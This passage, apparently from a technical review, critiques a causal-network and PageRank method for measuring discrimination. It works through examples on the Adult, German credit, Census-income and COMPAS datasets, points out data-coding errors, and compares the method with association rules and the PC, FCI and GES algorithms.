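An individual has many attributes, so the walks need several starting nodes. Bonchi and colleagues use personalized PageRank, a version of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. In ordinary PageRank, an imaginary reader follows links from page to page and occasionally jumps to a page chosen at random. A page's score is the share of time that the reader spends on it in the long run. In the personalized version, the jumps lead only to chosen pages, which here are the nodes for the person's own attributes, each with equal probability. The measure of discrimination is a ratio:

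PageRank ratio = PageRank of "refused" / (PageRank of "refused" + PageRank of "granted")

The definition does not fix how often the walk jumps back. A common choice is 15 percent of the time. More frequent jumps reduce the influence of longer paths.

The bank that refuses 60 percent of low-income applicants and 20 percent of the rest, whatever their sex, makes a useful check. Its network consists of the chains woman → low income → refused and man → other income → granted. Take a woman whose income is not low. Walks from "woman" reach "refused" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72 percent of the time, and walks from "other income" reach "granted" 85 percent of the time. Her ratio is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.85) = 0.46. The same calculation for all four kinds of applicant gives:

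| Applicant | Bank's refusal rate | PageRank ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, low income | 60% | 1 |
| Man, low income | 60% | 0.54 |
| Woman, other income | 20% | 0.46 |
| Man, other income | 20% | 0 |

The bank treats men and women with the same income identically, so there is no individual discrimination in the sense defined earlier. Yet their ratios differ by about half the scale, because a walk from "woman" goes through "low income" even when the woman has a good income. An applicant with no protected attribute can also have a high ratio, since low income alone leads to refusal. Luong and colleagues compare an applicant with similar people outside the protected group, which is closer to the legal question in individual cases.

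Analysts using this method can also miss discrimination against a subgroup, such as a bank turning down older women in particular. To test for this, they would start the walks from "woman" and "old". But the PageRank from two starting nodes is the average of the PageRanks from each, so the ratio for older women always lies between the ratio for women and the ratio for older people. If neither women nor older people fare worse than others overall, analysts can't tell from the ratio how the bank treats older women.

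The ratios of the 1,000 customers in the German data range from about 0.3 to 0.7 and form two separate clusters, while the ratios in the Adult data show no such split. More than 85 percent of the women, young people and young women in the Adult data have a ratio of at least 0.5, compared with about a fifth of the older people, single men and older single men in the German data. Bonchi and colleagues count the clean split in the German data as a success, but they do not check whether customers in the upper cluster fared worse than similar customers in the lower one.

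### Results on the other three datasets

The other three datasets, Adult, German credit and Census-income, do not record what an official decided about an applicant. Adult and Census-income (299,285 records and 40 attributes) record income instead. Bonchi and colleagues consider the German data more realistic because they concern credit, but the good and bad classes are based on customers' repayment history. The scores from these datasets therefore describe who earns more or repays more reliably, not how an employer or a bank treated applicants.

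| Dataset | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Unmarried 1; never married 0.996; young 0.995; black 0.994; women 0.98 | Husbands 0; men 0; people from India 0.002; older people 0.018 |
| German credit | Three ranges of time at current residence 1; over 52 years old 0.86; single men 0.791 | Unskilled residents 0; married or widowed men 0.12; up to 30 years old 0.186; women who are not single 0.294 |
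| Census-income | Infants 0.71; people not in the labor force 0.59 | People with doctorates 0; sales workers 0; Asians and Pacific Islanders 0 |

The scores on the Adult dataset agree with familiar income gaps. Walks from "never married" reach low income in an average of 1.21 steps, so most use a direct arrow, while walks from "woman" take 2.60 steps and usually pass through other attributes. Service occupations lie on 31 percent of women's walks to low income. Executive or managerial jobs lie on 58.7 percent of men's walks to high income and 80.6 percent of husbands'. For black people, leaving school after eleventh grade has an explained fraction of only 0.083.

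These fractions are less stable than the scores. When the program learned the time order on its own, the fraction for women through service occupations fell from 0.310 to 0.230, and the fraction for men through managerial jobs rose from 0.587 to 0.773. Whether these occupations explain anything in the legal sense is again a matter of judgment, because employers may have steered women into service work.

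Bonchi and colleagues also ran a program called Walktrap, which groups nodes together if short random walks tend to stay among them. It found two large communities in the Adult network, one around each income level. The low-income community included the nodes for women, black people and young people, and the high-income one included those for men, husbands and executives. The researchers see this as evidence that the network captured the causal structure well, although the high-income community also includes the node for "never worked".

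The German results are harder to believe. Time at current residence takes whole-number values from 1 to 4, so the three ranges with a score of 1 include every customer, and the three groups can't all have done worse than the rest. Random walks from two of these ranges take an average of six steps to reach the bad class, which suggests the scores come from long chains of weak links. Only four nodes in the network lead to the good class more often than to the bad one, although 70 percent of the customers are good risks.

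Single men score 0.791 and women who are not single score 0.294, which would mean that the women are the favored group, but in the public file 35 percent of those women are in the bad class, compared with 27 percent of the single men. The data contain coding errors, but these can't explain the contradiction, because the score and the percentages use the same codes.

In Census-income the scores are less extreme, and the top of the list has little to do with discrimination. The highest score belongs to children under one year old, who don't earn $50,000. Another of the top five entries, with a score of 0.55, is a range of the survey's statistical weight, which is the number of people in the population each respondent represents. The program scores every attribute value in the table, so the analyst has to remove columns like this one before building the network.

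## Checking a finding against association rules and other causal methods

Bonchi and colleagues compared their network with association rules on three of their datasets. Besides the Berkeley data, the two methods disagree on two others. In the Adult data, the network flags discrimination against black people that a rule search can miss. In the German credit data, the rules show a large gap for foreign workers, but the network shows no discrimination against them. The researchers did not compare their network with Mancuhan and Clifton's, citing "repeatability issues".

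### Black people in the Adult data

Black people in the Adult data have low incomes more often than everyone else, and the network gives them a discrimination score close to 1. But only 4,119 of the 48,842 records match the rule "if black, then low income". Its support is 8.4 percent, so a search with a minimum support of 10 percent misses it. Bonchi and colleagues add that a lower minimum might produce an overwhelming number of rules.

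The 10 percent minimum determined the result of this comparison, because Black people make up only 9.6 percent of the records and no rule about them could reach it. Ruggieri and colleagues used far lower minimums. The large number of rules also comes from combining attributes, whereas the discrimination score covers one attribute value at a time. A fairer comparison would use rules with a single condition. The Adult network has 90 nodes besides the two income levels, so there are only 90 such rules for low income, and an analyst can read them all without setting any minimum.

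The choice of measure matters more here. The rule's lift is only 1.16, because most people in the data have low incomes whatever their race. An analyst who set the threshold at 1.25 would miss it. But only 12.1 percent of black people have high incomes, compared with 25.2 percent of everyone else. The ratio is 0.48, far below the four-fifths mark.

### Foreign workers in the German credit data

Bonchi and colleagues report a risk difference of 0.244 for foreign workers. Their table contains an error, since its rows do not add up to its totals. The public file has these counts:

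| Label in the file | Bad risks | Good risks | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign worker | 296 | 667 | 30.7% |
| Not a foreign worker | 4 | 33 | 10.8% |

The risk difference is 0.199. The network has no arrows to or from "foreign worker." The researchers defend this result by arguing that the group is not very significant, because it contains 963 of the 1,000 customers.

That argument concerns the size of the comparison group, which has only 37 people. It does not show that the two groups fared alike. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The program's pruning is stricter than that test. An arrow from "foreign worker" to "bad risk" improves the log-likelihood by 4.0. If "bad risk" already has one other cause, unrelated to foreign status, the arrow adds 6.9 to the penalty, so the program leaves it out. With 2,000 customers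 and the same percentages, the gain would be 8.1 and the added penalty 7.6, so the program would keep the arrow.

An unconnected node can mean either that there is no gap or that there are too few records to establish one. The analyst has to go back to the four-cell table to find out which, and in this case there are too few records.

### Errors in the German credit data

The labels in that table are also wrong, because the data file has the foreign-worker codes reversed. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) cites *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set* (2019), by the statistician Ulrike Grömping, for this finding. The correction is easy to believe, because the records date from 1973 to 1975 and a German bank is unlikely to have had 963 foreign workers among 1,000 customers.

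With the labels corrected, there are 37 foreign workers, and 10.8 percent of them are bad risks, compared with 30.7 percent of everyone else. The risk difference becomes −0.199, so the rules' finding reverses. Rules that list foreign workers as a protected group, as Ruggieri and colleagues' do, were actually about the majority, who were not foreign workers. The network has no arrow to reverse, but the researchers' explanation for the missing arrow does not hold, because it took the larger group to be the foreign one.

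Even the corrected gap is weak evidence of how the bank treated foreign workers. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the corrected version of the file, the records are a sample of actual credits, so people the bank turned away are missing. If the bank demanded more of foreign workers than of others, it would have lent only to the safest of them, who would have defaulted less often. Discrimination against foreign workers would therefore lower their share of bad risks, but a low share could equally mean that they were more careful borrowers.

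The sample also contains far more bad credits than the bank had, which distorts every difference between percentages. If 5 percent of the bank's credits actually went bad, the gap between foreign workers and others would be about 4 percentage points instead of 20. Arrow weights are differences of the same kind, so the distortion affects the network as much as the rules.

The errors do more damage to the findings about women. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, non-single women and single men share a code, so nobody can recover a customer's sex from the file. The old documentation described everyone with that code as a non-single woman. Ruggieri and colleagues' rules about non-single women, including those with lifts of 4.15 and 6.06, therefore describe a mixture of men and women. The network's scores have the same defect. The group labeled "women who are not single", which has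 a score of 0.294, includes the single men, so the group labeled "single men", which has a score of 0.791, must consist of other people.

The repository has offered the corrected file since November 2019. Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, used Grömping's corrected data, but other researchers have kept using the old file. An analyst who wants to compare men and women needs a different dataset altogether.

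### Path-specific effects

Association rules are a weak benchmark for a causal method, and most work on causal fairness uses Pearl's framework. Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues describe the Suppes-Bayes network as the only published algorithm for discovering causal graphs for fairness purposes. They write that other researchers either assume they know the graph or learn it with PC, a general-purpose algorithm. Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu use PC, and measure direct and indirect discrimination as path-specific effects.

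A path-specific effect is the change in the probability of a decision that group membership causes along chosen paths only. For the direct path, the analyst asks how often the bank would refuse members of a minority if they had the same incomes and addresses as everyone else, and subtracts the rate at which it refuses everyone else. If there are no confounders, the records are enough to calculate this:

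direct effect = sum over m of [P(refused | minority, m) − P(refused | others, m)] × P(m | others)

Here m stands for each combination of mediator values, such as low income and a particular address. Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues print a version whose last factor is instead the share of all applicants with each value, which does not match their own definition when the attribute is a mediator.

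Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, half of them from a minority. It refuses 10 percent of applicants at the least, plus 20 percentage points for a low income, 15 for living in a certain neighborhood and 5 for belonging to the minority. Half of the minority have low incomes and 40 percent live in the neighborhood, compared with 30 and 20 percent of everyone else. Within each group, income and neighborhood are unrelated. The bank refuses 31 percent of the minority and 19 percent of the others, a gap of 12 points:

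| Path from minority to refusal | Effect | Share of the gap | Share of random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 points | 42% | 23% |
| Through low income | 4 points | 33% | 38% |
| Through the neighborhood | 3 points | 25% | 38% |

If the law accepts income as a ground but not neighborhood, 8 of the 12 points are unlawful. The walks give a discrimination score of 1 and an explained fraction of 38 percent. They also make direct treatment, the largest part of the problem, look like the smallest.

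The explained fraction can even rise when income accounts for less of the gap. If the bank cut its penalty for a low income from 20 points to 5, income would account for only 11 percent of the gap. The arrow from "minority" to "low income" would keep its weight of 0.20, but the direct arrow's weight would fall from 0.12 to 0.09 because the overall gap had shrunk. The explained fraction would therefore rise to 41 percent.

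Estimates of path-specific effects can be wrong if the causal graph is wrong or a confounder is unrecorded. Someone also has to decide how to classify a path that runs through both a lawful and an unlawful attribute. Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues count any path with at least one lawful attribute as explained. Under that rule, if low incomes pushed minority applicants into the neighborhood, the bank's redlining of those applicants would count as lawful, though a court might well disagree.

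### The network beside PC, FCI and GES

Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues carried out the main independent test of the method in 2022. They took six public datasets, learned a graph from each with several algorithms, and calculated path-specific effects on every graph. For the Suppes-Bayes network they used Bonchi and colleagues' own program. The three main alternatives were:

- PC starts with a link between every two attributes, removes a link if the two are independent once certain others are held fixed, and then works out as many directions as it can.
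- FCI extends PC to allow for unrecorded confounders, and marks the links that may be due to one.
- GES starts with no links, adds the one that most improves the BIC score until none does, and then removes links in the same way.

All the algorithms used the same time order. PC, FCI and GES often do not determine the direction of a link. In those cases the researchers tried each direction that the rest of the graph allowed and reported the range of results.

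In causal fairness, a direct arrow from a protected attribute to the outcome is the most serious finding, because researchers treat a direct effect as discriminatory whatever else the graph contains. The algorithms often disagreed about it:

| Dataset | Arrow in question | PC | FCI | GES | Suppes-Bayes network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race to reoffending | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adult | Sex to income | No | No | No | Yes |
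| German credit | Sex to default | No | No | No | No |
| Boston housing | Race to house value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Communities and crime | Race to violent crime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Suppes-Bayes network differed from all the others in two of the five cases. It included an arrow that the others lacked in one case and omitted an arrow that they all had in the other, so it isn't simply stricter or looser than the rest. In the sixth dataset, a Dutch census of 60,420 people, all four graphs gave a total effect of sex on occupation of about 0.3 to women's disadvantage, although PC and FCI allowed 17 causal paths between sex and occupation and GES allowed only four.

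#### COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The dataset covers 5,915 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The outcome in this test was whether they reoffended within two years, not a decision by the program or a court.

The Suppes-Bayes network split into two unconnected parts, one containing non-white defendants and reoffending, the other containing white defendants and not reoffending. Every completed walk from "non-white" therefore ended in reoffending. Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues considered such extreme scores trivial, so they dropped the random walks, read the network as an ordinary causal graph, and calculated the effects as they did for the other algorithms. The main text of their shorter 2023 workshop version does not mention the split or the change of method, so its readers could easily mistake the results for a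 test of the walk scores.

The walks had indicated total discrimination against non-white defendants, but reading the same network as an ordinary graph reversed that finding. The network had no direct arrow from race to reoffending, and every indirect path ran through the number of prior offenses. The researchers had classed prior offenses as a legitimate explanation, so unexplained discrimination was measured as zero. Someone who thinks the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct would not accept that classification.

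The other graphs were not stable either. The raw gap in reoffending was 0.125, and the total effect of race ranged from 0.050 on one reading of the FCI graph to the full 0.125 on some readings of the PC and GES graphs. Reversing one link in the PC graph, between race and age, changed indirect discrimination from 0.096 against non-white defendants to 0.064 in their favor.

It makes no sense for race to cause age or for age to cause race. The two probably correlate in these records because of who gets arrested. The link could point either way only because the researchers had put both attributes on the same level of the time order. An analyst would do better to forbid arrows between such attributes, whichever algorithm they use.

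#### Adult and German credit

The researchers used 32,561 records and seven attributes from the Adult dataset. On the GES graph, the total effect of sex on income was between 0.157 and 0.196, depending on the direction of the link between sex and age. PC, FCI and GES all attributed the effect to indirect paths through attributes such as marital status and education, and only the Suppes-Bayes network had a direct arrow from sex to income.

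One possible reason is how the data were prepared. PC, FCI and GES used exact numbers for age and weekly working hours, but the Suppes-Bayes network needs categories, so its graph has nodes such as "young" and "low hours". If women in the low-hours category work fewer hours than the men in it, the categories could have produced a false direct arrow, as in the earlier example of exact incomes. Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues leave the effect of such preparation to future work. An analyst can check for it by dividing the hours into narrower ranges and running the program again.

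In the German credit data, the disagreement was about what kind of gap there was:

| Algorithm | Path from sex to default | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Suppes-Bayes network | Through age | Indirect discrimination |
| FCI | Through credit amount | Explained |
| PC | Several possible paths, including the one through age | Depends on the directions |
| GES | None | No effect |

Using the same 1,000 customers, an analyst with the first graph would report discrimination against women, while one with the second would report a lawful difference. The effects were small, at most 0.074. The path through age also assumes that being a woman makes a person young. This test used the old file, in which the sexes cannot be told apart, so none of the four results is evidence about women.

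#### What the comparison can settle

Nobody knows the true causal graph for any of these six datasets, so the test shows that the algorithms disagree but not which is right. Choosing the result that most algorithms agree on does not help much, because PC and FCI begin with the same independence tests and will tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, GES and the Suppes-Bayes network both rely on the BIC, which may be why both left out the direct arrow in COMPAS.

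In the only part of their study with a known answer, Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues generated artificial data from their own graph of six variables and seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES found all seven links and the direction of four, and could not have determined the other three directions from the data alone. The researchers did not use these data, which were continuous, to test the Suppes-Bayes program, the method built for fairness.

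An analyst can test how reliable the program is for a particular case by generating artificial tables of applications with the same columns and about the same number of rows as the real one. The applications follow a known lending rule, such as one that adds 5 percentage points to the refusal rate for women, and the analyst checks whether the program draws an arrow from "woman" to "refused". If it often misses the arrow, the lack of one in the real network is little evidence that the lender didn't discriminate. The analyst can then repeat the test with a rule that ignores sex. If the arrow appears just as often, finding it in the real network is little evidence of discrimination.
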